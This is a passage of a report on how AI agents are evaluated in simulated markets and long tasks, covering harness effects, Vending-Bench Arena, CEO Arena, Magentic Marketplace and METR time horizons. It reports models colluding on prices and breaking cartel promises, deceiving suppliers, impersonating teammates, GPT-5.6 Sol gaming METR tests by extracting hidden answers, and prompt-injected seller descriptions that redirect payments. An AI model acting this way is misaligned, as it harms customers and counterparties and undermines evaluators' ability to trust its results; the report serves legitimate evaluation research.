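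Discarding old reasoning did not hurt the models' performance in the adding task, but it hurt performance a lot in these games. This is probably because the reasoning contains different information in each case. A puzzle game shows the player a grid but not the rule that explains it, so the rule exists only in the player's reasoning until the player writes it down.

The same post mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only the images on screen. OpenAI was puzzled that a model able to do that scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On its own, the completed game doesn't show how much the harness contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model again with different memory and tools.

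### What the gap implies for strategic tasks

A poor memory design can largely hide a model's ability, so a weak result in a business simulation with a minimal harness is not good evidence of weak strategy. Comparisons across harnesses are also misleading. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

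The gap may be a different size on strategic tasks. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. A rule that Astra works out on turn 20 is still true on turn 200, so keeping the reasoning behind it is useful. In strategic tasks, a supplier's prices and a rival's tactics change, so an agent that keeps its old conclusions about them will keep some that are no longer true.

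Results from simulated businesses and strategy games are mixed in the same way. The richer of MerchantBench's two harnesses nearly tripled Qwen3.7-Max's final assets but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 29%, reversing the two models' ranking. The briefings in Civilization V helped some models and hurt others.

A card game that fits in the context window doesn't test the choice between truncation and compaction, and this gap matters when predicting long results from short ones. In a year-long simulation, that choice may determine whether the agent remembers an unpaid invoice. A model that has good judgement but takes poor notes could lead the short ranking and finish in the middle of the long one, then rise if someone improved the harness.

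### A common harness or each model's best

ARC Prize argues that its Standard harness makes comparisons fair because it gives models from different companies the same minimal interface. It also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, because those match what people deploy. OpenAI also sells access to the interface it recommends, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

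Using the same harness for every model isn't neutral. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so a harness that discards it puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. Discarding it might hurt another company's models less.

Using each model's best harness also has drawbacks. The score then includes the provider's engineering, so a company with a better memory system could outrank one with a better model. Outsiders also can't read the private reasoning that the adapter carries forward, so they can't check what the agent remembered. Separating the model from the harness is even harder when the agent builds its own tools. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and in one maze game it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

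Which score to use depends on the question. A company that will run Astra through OpenAI's own system should look at the adapter score. Someone who wants to know whether a ranking of models would hold with different software needs results from a common harness, preferably several. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of result.

Nobody has yet separated the model's contribution from the harness's in general. Chen and colleagues write that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They also list the split between model and harness among the field's most consequential open measurement problems. Their claim that the harness is often the limit is plausible, but it is hard to say how often without measuring the split.

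To separate the effect of memory from that of the model, a study would have to run every model with every memory design. On FM-Bench, testing 15 models with three memory designs and three seeds would take 135 runs, or about 240,000 model calls, three times as many as its solo track needed. Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, testing each of seven models with nine history lengths.

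In their published averages for one game, the Public Goods Game, differences between models account for about 79% of the variation in cooperation across history lengths from two rounds to 80, and history length accounts for 11%. The remaining 10% comes from models reacting differently to the same change in length, and only this part can change how the models rank. For example, GPT-OSS-120B was the fourth most cooperative of the seven models when agents saw two rounds and the least cooperative when they saw 80.

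Those shares depend on which models take part. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated at least 97% of the time at all of those lengths. Without them, the models' share drops to 55% and the share for history length rises to 32%. Memory design would probably also have a larger share in a long-horizon benchmark that compared only the newest flagship models, because they differ less from one another than a group that includes old and small models.

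## What changes when the competitors are other adaptive agents?

Most simulated businesses place the agent in a market that follows fixed rules, so an agent that finds a profitable price can usually keep charging it. When other language models run the competing firms, they can match that price, undercut it or propose a deal.

### Why beating fixed opponents isn't enough

Suppose three vending machines side by side sell a total of 60 bottles of water a day. Each bottle costs the operator $1.50. Customers buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine sells 20 bottles and makes a profit of $13 a day. If one operator cuts its price to $2.14 and the others never react, it sells all 60 bottles and makes $38.40 a day for the rest of the year.

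The gain from undercutting lasts about a day when rivals react. If they match the new price, each machine goes back to selling 20 bottles a day and makes $12.80. If they retaliate and the price falls to $1.60 everywhere, each machine makes $2 a day, and after three days the undercutter has lost more than it gained. Whether undercutting pays depends on how the rivals respond. The agent can learn this only by observing the rivals, who are also observing it.

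Rivals also compete for the same bargains. In FM-Bench's shared world, an agent that haggles too long over a footballer may lose him to another model.

Adaptive rivals can also make agreements. The three operators could all promise to stay at $2.15, and the threat of a price war gives each a reason to keep its promise while many days remain. The threat weakens towards the end of the year and disappears on the last day. A one-off bargaining game has no such threat, so it can't show whether an agent would keep an agreement that lasts for months.

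### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena is Andon Labs' competitive version of its year-long vending simulation. Each model runs its own machine at a shared location, with its own bank balance. TechFeed reports that the agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to Inc. Russia, they know that the others are AI models, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which. They can also report a rival to "management".

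A model's solo result has not reliably predicted its place in the Arena. In April 2026, Blockchain News relayed reports that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 there, although Opus 4.7 leads the solo leaderboard by $10,937 to $7,524. In May, Claude Opus 4.8 lost to both.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests why competition can expose a weakness in pricing. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, but Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its rivals' and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". An operator with no nearby competitors can probably charge a little too much and still make sales.

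In June, Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But it won both tracks of the football simulation, including the one with 14 other models. Doing well against adaptive rivals in one market evidently doesn't guarantee doing well in another.

Published balances are available for both versions in the two most recent rounds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the solo figures for the September models.

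| Round | Model | Arena balance | Solo balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, six games | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $9,619 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $11,182 |
| | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | – |
| September 2026, four games | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

In July, the top two models reversed their solo order in the Arena. But only about $400 separated them there, and Opus 5's solo lead is smaller than the published spread of its own results. In September, GPT-6 Sol was clearly first in both versions, while the other two models swapped places with only $164 between them in the Arena. The most striking reversal was in April, though the account of it is second-hand.

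All five models with both solo and Arena results made less money in the Arena, where they had rivals. Their Arena balances ranged from 63% of the solo balance for Opus 5 to 88% for Opus 5.5. A solo score therefore partly measures how well a model exploits customers who cannot buy elsewhere.

GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games, but if three equally good models played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's lead of more than $2,400 is better evidence than its win count.

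Outsiders can't run more games to check. As of May 2026, Andon Labs had not published runnable code for the task, according to a note by elizaOS, whose developers rebuilt the original Vending-Bench from its paper.

### Price agreements and their breach

The July round included an agreement much like the one in the example. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, promising that they would all sell out in a couple of days at a profit. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in a blog post by Reece (2026).

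Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the $2.14 price the next day. Inc. Russia reports that Sol then complained to management about Opus and asked for a fine or disqualification, although Sol had broken the agreement first. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint received the same automatic reply and that no one intervened.

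The example shows why this breach may have been profitable. An undercutter whose rivals only match its price gains $25.40 on the first day and then loses 20 cents a day, so its losses would take about four months to cancel the gain. Only a harsher response would therefore make cheating costly.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games and broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also tried to divide product categories among the machines and offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices at levels it set. It still finished behind Sol, but that doesn't prove the broken deals hurt it, because nobody knows what it would have earned by keeping them.

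Opus 5 gained little by ignoring customers. It paid $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while Sol paid $655. If Opus 5 owed about as much as Sol, refusing to pay saved it about $108 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance. The $11,182 that TechRepublic reports as Opus 5's result in competition is its solo score.

Models had formed cartels in earlier rounds too. Claude World, summarising a February post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 into an agreement to charge $3.00 for water and $2.50 for standard items. In the June round, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

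GPT-5.5 nevertheless finished ahead of Fable 5, possibly because it stayed out of the agreements. When two machines hold a high price, a third can charge slightly less and take most of the customers. Andon Labs doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 got ahead this way, but by this logic one model can ruin a cartel by refusing to join.

Andon Labs also counted cartels in its other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed them in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which may explain part of the gap. But its emails were also more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to propose coordination.

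None of the three models in the September round colluded, though Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. Four games are too few to tell whether newer models are less inclined to collude or these three just happened not to reach a deal.

### Separating an agent's own returns from its effect on rivals

A model can do well in a shared market because it manages its firm well or because its rivals manage theirs badly. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) tries to separate these effects. Eight companies each start with $500,000 in cash and the same stock, and the simulation lasts 500 days. The agents running the companies set prices, order goods, advertise, develop products and bid for large contracts. They all revise their policies at the same time, every seven days, and can't message one another. For each decision, an agent starts a new conversation that contains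 its own memory file and a factual briefing.

Customers choose among all the companies' offers or buy nothing. The probability that a customer picks a given offer is

P = e^v / (e^v_out + sum of e^v over all offers)

where v is the offer's attractiveness and v_out is the attractiveness of not buying. Suppose each company has one offer and all nine terms in the denominator equal 1. Each company then has a 1/9 chance of making the sale, or 11.1%. If one company improves its offer enough to double its term, its chance rises to 2/10, or 20%, and each rival's falls to 10%. If all the rivals do the same, everyone's chance is 2/17, or 11.8%. All eight companies have then paid for an improvement that brought in hardly any extra customers.

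To evaluate an agent, Yan and colleagues compare two runs with the same seed. In one, all eight language models compete. In the other, a fixed policy called Rule CEO takes over that agent's company, while the other seven models keep theirs and remain free to adapt. They call this matched replacement. It produces three numbers:

- private return = the agent's score − Rule CEO's score in the same company
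- effect on rivals = the other seven companies' total score alongside the agent − their total alongside Rule CEO
- market difference = private return + effect on rivals

The full line-up and the eight line-ups with one company replaced, each run on three seeds, make 27 main runs. Another 26 runs check robustness. Eighteen repeat all nine line-ups twice on one seed, and in the other eight the replaced company keeps its initial settings.

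A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value, so a negative score means it lost money. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

| Agent | Mean score | Private return | Effect on seven rivals | Market difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 116 | 350 | 467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 23 | 134 | 157 |
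| Rule CEO | −47 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | 109 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Only three of the eight models made money on average. Rule CEO lost $47,000 but did better than the other five. Of the 216 company results in the main runs, 145 were negative and 16 were bankruptcies. Yan and colleagues chose Rule CEO after a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, which gave it an advantage much like that of the CEO-Bench script.

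Astra and Sol were the two most profitable models, but they had opposite effects on their rivals' profits. Sol spent more on advertising and capacity and took customers from other companies, whose revenue fell by more than they saved. Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. All three full line-ups lost money overall, so Astra's market difference of $467,000 means the companies together lost less than they would have with Rule CEO in its place.

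The choice of measure also changes which agent ranks first. Astra has the higher mean score, averaged over eight line-ups, while Sol has the higher private return, which compares it with Rule CEO in the full line-up only.

The nine agents kept the same order when Yan and colleagues averaged the three sets of runs on one seed, though some swapped places in individual runs. Replacing Rule CEO with the company that took no action did not change the sign of the market difference for seven of the eight models. Qwen's small profit is less certain because its average changed sign between repeats.

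Effects between particular pairs of models are much harder to establish. There are 56 such pairs, counting A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A. Yan and colleagues describe four as comparatively stable because the average effect over five observations was larger than the standard deviation. But if every true effect were zero and the observations were independent, about five of the 56 pairs would pass that test by chance, so the four pairs are useful leads at most. In one of them, Doubao copied DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes undercut them, a reaction that a fixed opponent never shows.

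*CEO Arena* does not test the models against fixed rivals, so it can't show how much the ranking would change if rivals didn't adapt.

### A supply chain and a job market

An agent also has to deal with firms that aren't its competitors. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers that negotiate and trade for 90 days, each trying to maximise its own net income. The model under test runs one roaster. The same reference agents run the other five firms for every model, so, unlike in Vending-Bench Arena, scores don't depend on which models are matched against each other.

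Every model earned more than a roaster that did nothing, and most made a profit. The better models communicated more with other firms. This may have led to better deals, or more capable models may just write more emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept producing coherent assessments and plans but repeatedly chose to do nothing, much like the agents that stopped managing their online shops in MerchantBench. Inactivity may do more harm here than in a shop that fills its orders automatically, because a supplier or retailer that hears nothing can deal with the other roaster.

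*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market in which agents choose between earning now and investing for later. In each round, an agent either bids for work or trains in one skill and earns nothing. Training closes 10% of the gap between the agent's current skill and the maximum of 1, so a skill of 0.5 rises to 0.55. Nobody can see an agent's skill directly, but everyone can see its reputation, which depends mostly on recent work.

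The platform scores each bid by reputation^0.6 × (budget/price)^0.4, then adds some randomness. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for the client's full budget scores the same as one with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for about 65% of it. An agent can therefore win work by cutting its price now or by building a reputation that lets it charge more later. The better choice depends on what its rivals do.

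Eight models from 2025 and two scripted agents competed for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest market share, 15.0%. It won jobs at an average of 55% of the budget and trained in only 2.9% of rounds. GPT-5 trained even less and came second with 14.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and had 10.9%. Every model did better than both scripted agents except Llama 4 Maverick, which never trained and did worse than both.

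This doesn't show that investing in training is a mistake, because the return depended on the market's rules. Agents received a flat fee however well they did the job. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, agents trained more over time. When the researchers published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices kept falling and training declined. An agent that correctly decides not to train under one set of rules may look short-sighted under another.

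The harness also affected results here. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, think about their rivals and plan ahead gained 1.5 times the market share of agents that used the same underlying model with standard prompts.

### What counts as competence when collusion pays

If the score is the final bank balance, a lasting cartel counts as good management. In the vending example, holding the price at $2.15 instead of $1.60 earns each of the three operators an extra $11 a day. Customers pay the full $33, but their losses don't appear in anyone's score.

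An agent's incentive to cooperate also depends on its instructions. TechRepublic describes the models' mission in the Arena as making more money than the others, while Andon Labs equates winning with maximising the money balance over time. A cartel that gives everyone an extra $11 a day helps an agent maximise its balance but doesn't help it earn more than the others. To finish ahead of its partners, an agent has to break the agreement, so a ranking based on who beat whom rewards betrayal more than one based on money.

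Scoring only profit earned within the rules would require clear rules, which the Arena doesn't appear to have. Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether rivals might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation didn't forbid coordinating prices, and raised the price of its core drinks by about 34%. Claude Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A model that coordinates prices because no rule forbids it hasn't necessarily misread the task, but its owner could be prosecuted if the model did so in a real market.

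If a designer added fines, the profitability of collusion would depend on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. If the cartel in the example had a 1% chance of detection each day and each operator faced a $1,000 fine, the expected cost to an operator would be $10 a day, a dollar less than it gains from the cartel. Doubling the fine would make collusion unprofitable, but the test would then mostly show whether a model can calculate the odds. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, Andon Labs thought it did so more from fear of the consequences than on ethical grounds. An explicit ban, with violations reported separately from profit, would give a buyer more useful information.

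Bluffing or breaking a promise in a game may not be dishonest. *Cattle Trade* rewards players for bluffing, and the vending models often recognized that they were in a simulation, so they may have treated a broken promise as a legitimate move. According to Inc. Russia, Petersson accepts this distinction between games and real life for people, who can usually tell the two apart, but argues that nobody has shown that current models can. The researchers also acknowledged that Vending-Bench offers individual observations more than firm grounds for comparing the models' trustworthiness.

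Judging a model by its benefit to the market has a different problem, because the market difference in *CEO Arena* adds up the companies' scores and leaves out their customers. A successful cartel would therefore raise it. The agents can't negotiate a cartel because they can't talk to each other, but companies that follow one another's prices could still end up charging more. Astra's good effect on its rivals might therefore come from efficient management or from softer competition, which would affect customers very differently. Yan and colleagues state that company returns exclude consumer welfare.

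In the simulated job market, publishing prices made work cheaper for clients but discouraged agents from improving their skills, so the lower prices could come with worse work.

An informative experiment would be to rerun Vending-Bench Arena with the same models but no email between them. A model that lost its lead without email had probably gained it by making or breaking deals. Keeping the lead would be stronger evidence that the model runs its machine better than the others.

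## How do other parties exploit agents in simulated markets?

The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena depended on what the operators agreed to and whether they kept to it. A rival can also make money without any agreement by noticing that an agent always reacts the same way to the same situation.

Exploitation here means that a counterparty gains from a predictable weakness in the agent. A supplier exploits a buyer if it charges more because it has learned that the buyer never walks away, but not if it charges more because its own costs have risen. To tell the two apart, one could replace the buyer with one that sometimes walks away and see whether the supplier's extra profit disappears. Human customers can exploit agents too. Anthropic staff goaded a real vending agent into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

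Poker researchers define a strategy's exploitability exactly, as how much more an opponent who knows the strategy perfectly could win against it than against an equilibrium strategy. Markets have no such clear baseline, because both sides normally gain from a trade and there are many reasonable ways to divide the gain.

Repetition matters because a rival has to discover a weakness before exploiting it. Suppose most buyers accept a seller's "final offer" half the time, and one agent accepts it 70% of the time. Ten meetings are too few for the seller to tell this agent from other buyers. After a hundred, the standard error of the seller's estimate is under 5 percentage points, so the 20-point difference is clear.

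The seller may not need to meet the same agent a hundred times. If a hundred customers use agents built on the same model and harness, those agents probably share the same habits, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the next. A seller could also pay for access to the model and practise on it privately.

### A buyer who always meets halfway

Suppose an agent buys parts that its shop can resell for $150 each. It opens every negotiation at $80 and settles halfway between the two opening offers. The seller first asks for $120, so they agree on $100. After each deal, the seller raises its opening price by $2, so each part costs the agent $1 more than the last.

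| Deal | Seller's opening price | Agreed price | Buyer's profit | Total overpaid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $100 | $50 | $0 |
| 2 | $122 | $101 | $49 | $1 |
| 10 | $138 | $109 | $41 | $45 |
| 25 | $168 | $124 | $26 | $300 |
| 50 | $218 | $149 | $1 | $1,225 |

The first increase costs the buyer one dollar. Over fifty deals the increases cost it $1,225, almost half of the $2,500 it would have earned at a steady price of $100. The buyer still makes a profit on every deal, so no single purchase looks like a mistake. From deal 17 onwards, the seller's opening price is higher than the shop's resale price. A person would probably question that, but the buyer keeps meeting the seller halfway.

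Meeting halfway is reasonable with a stranger in a single deal, so this agent might well get a good score in a short bargaining game. The increase is also hard to detect early on. If prices normally vary with a standard deviation of $10, an estimate of the trend from ten deals has a standard error of about $1.10 per deal, which is larger than the trend itself. After fifty deals, the standard error is about 10 cents.

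A short test could still reveal the weakness if designed to. In three separate negotiations, with the seller opening at $120, $160 and $200, the agreed price would rise by $20 each time. A ten-minute contest between models is less likely to reveal the weakness because the opponents have too little time to experiment. Neither test would show whether, over fifty deals, the agent would notice the increase and change its approach.

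### Buyers who take the first offer

The best-known tests of exploitable buyers come from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market where assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The assistant searches for businesses, messages them, receives proposals and pays for one. It gains only if the order includes everything the customer asked for, and it gains more when the price is lower. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

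To test manipulation, the team changed how businesses described themselves. Some claimed fake awards, invented satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in the description that looked like an instruction to the model, such as an order to always choose this restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the more aggressive injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the manipulator.

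Sellers could also win business without lying, by replying first. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, even in the market where it compared offers most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted obvious manipulation but still took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

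Accepting the first proposal saves time and does the customer no harm when the proposals are equally good. But when assistants started with a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first.

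No seller in this market discovered the weakness on its own. The team describes its markets as static, meaning that agents did not need to learn from earlier requests and outcomes. The results therefore show what a seller could exploit, but not how quickly it would find the weakness. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested.

### Auctions against rivals that adjust their prices

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against opponents that do react. Its benchmark, Bazaar, is unrelated to Lech Mazur's market game of the same name. One language model competes with three scripted sellers for 24 customers over about 79 rounds. In every round, each customer holds a separate sealed auction. Each seller offers a product with three attributes, each at one of five levels, and names a price. The customer picks the offer whose value most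 exceeds its price. The sellers see only which offer won, so the model has to infer what each customer wants.

The scripted sellers behave much like the seller in the bargaining example. They start with a $3 profit margin for each customer, raise it by $0.50 to $1.50 after a win, and lower it by $0.25 to $0.75 after a loss, so the average increase is twice the average decrease.

| Model and reasoning effort | Profit | Auctions won | Lost by underpricing | Lost by not winning |
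|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra high | $2,976 | 67.8% | $3,628 | $2,678 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | $2,614 | 77.9% | $4,264 | $1,565 |
| GPT-5.4, high | $1,936 | 76.0% | $5,058 | $1,570 |
| GPT-5.4, none | $266 | 36.2% | $3,054 | $7,703 |

The last two columns compare the model with an ideal seller that knows every customer's preferences and the rivals' bids. Even Claude Opus 4.6 earned only 32% as much as that seller. Gemini won more auctions than Claude but made less money. For every dollar it earned, it gave up another $1.63 by charging too little in auctions it won. The customers here are formulas and do nothing to encourage low prices. A customer that learned to threaten to leave might get even lower prices.

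Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 win twice as many auctions but didn't stop it from underpricing. Its total loss from underpricing rose by about $2,000, mainly because of the extra wins, while its loss per auction won fell by about a fifth.

Ahmed and colleagues call margin the skill that separates the models, because profit correlates at 0.99 with margin per win and at 0.88 with win rate, the share of auctions won. But profit is roughly the product of the two, so both correlations were bound to be high. Margin per win varied about sixfold across the entries and win rate about twofold, which gives margin more influence on the ranking.

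The opponents leave one obvious weakness unexploited. Every seller sees the winning product and price, so if a model repeats a winning bid, its rivals can predict its next bid. If the model wins a customer by offering levels 3, 2 and 1 of the three attributes at $84, it makes $6.50 under the published cost rules. A rival that specialises in the first attribute could offer the same product at $83.99 and make $7.59. The scripted sellers never do this, because each always offers the same product and changes only its price. A rival that could copy bids would probably take many of these customers.

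### Models that exploit others

Language models can also exploit other parties. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), they competed against simple rules that respond to a rival's price by undercutting it in the short term. The models quickly learned to keep prices from falling to cost by setting a high price, which the rules followed upwards. This is only partly exploitation, because the rules' owners may also profit from the higher prices, at the customers' expense.

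The same study comes closest to testing an opponent that learns while playing against a language model. The models earned high profits against standard learning algorithms, which explored in the early rounds by setting prices largely at random. An algorithm that had already finished exploring might do better. A more direct test would be to freeze one language-model agent, let a seller train against it for thousands of deals, and compare the seller's profit at the start and end.

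Some suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are dishonest, but the newest models deceive suppliers as well. Andon Labs reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this down as a policy. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, in an earlier round of the Arena, steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold stock at a markup to competitors that badly needed it.

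An agent can also exploit others by lying about who it is. In a team version of the Arena, GLM-5 agents reportedly persuaded Claude agents that they were teammates. Unlike the rising price, this deception can work in a single conversation, so a short game could test for it. A simple defence would be a code that only real teammates know, as long as none of them reveals it.

### Whether memory protects an agent

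Memory could protect the buyer in the bargaining example. If the buyer looked up the last price and refused to pay more, the price would stay at $100, as long as the seller still wanted the sale. But the buyer would get no parts if the seller's costs really did rise above $100.

A different use of memory would leave the buyer worse off. If the buyer opened $20 below whatever it paid last time, the seller's increases would push up both opening offers, and the price would soon rise by about $2 per deal instead of $1. The price would reach $150 at deal 27, and from then on the buyer would earn nothing, even if it refused to pay more than $150. Over fifty deals it would earn about $700, compared with $1,275 for the buyer that remembers nothing.

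Notes can also make an agent easier to predict. In the auction benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 kept a list of products and prices for each customer under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE". It still earned the most money, but no rival was trying to learn its bids.

The benchmark did test how agents cope with outdated notes, by changing the preferences of half the customers without warning between rounds 31 and 40. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change, raising their share of auctions won by 46 and 40 percentage points, but both ended about 19 points below their earlier peaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose notes were among the shortest, ended 3 points above its earlier peak. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that strong early beliefs are hard to revise. But models that had improved more also had more gains to lose, and the comparison covers only seven models.

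The models usually recorded in their notes that they were losing customers. Those that failed to recover then settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting their bids based on it. Similarly, a buyer might notice that a part costs more every month, attribute the increase to inflation and keep paying.

Records help most when someone makes a false claim about the past. A supplier that checked its own old invoices would catch Claude Opus 5.5's invented price history. But exploiters can use memory too. Grok 4.7 wrote down a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and a note like that lets an exploiter repeat a trick that worked without rediscovering it.

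In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the form of the price history also affected prices when only language models competed. Prices ended up near the monopoly level in some set-ups and at the competitive equilibrium in others. In the competitive set-ups, agents received summarised price histories and could see rivals' prices, which seems to have made it harder to coordinate on high prices. A memory design that reduces sellers' profits can therefore benefit their customers.

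## Do gains in software time horizons carry over to strategic contests?

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, has grown quickly. METR's tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the agent works on them alone. If the growth reflects a general ability to complete long tasks, it should also help forecast how well models will run a firm against rivals.

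### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to finish them as quickly as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one programmer an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

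An agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives a summary of the method). With t for the task's length and h for the horizon, the curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success and s sets how steeply it falls. At t = h, p is always 50%. If h is four hours and s is 1, the agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

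The horizon describes how hard a task is, so an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as one long task. METR's typical multi-hour task involves dependent steps, as in debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem.

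### Recent values and why they are unstable

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the estimated pace depends a good deal on which tasks are included. The January estimates of the horizon were one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so these figures are no longer exact.

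Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so the results gave little evidence of where it would start to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged test nearly saturated. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

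Cheating made the next estimate even less certain. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If the cheating attempts count as failures, Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

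METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are less certain than the January ones.

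### Why the gains might carry over

Programming projects and businesses both require an agent to plan, use tools, notice its mistakes and keep records. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. If so, an agent that gets better at stringing actions together in software should also do better at other long tasks.

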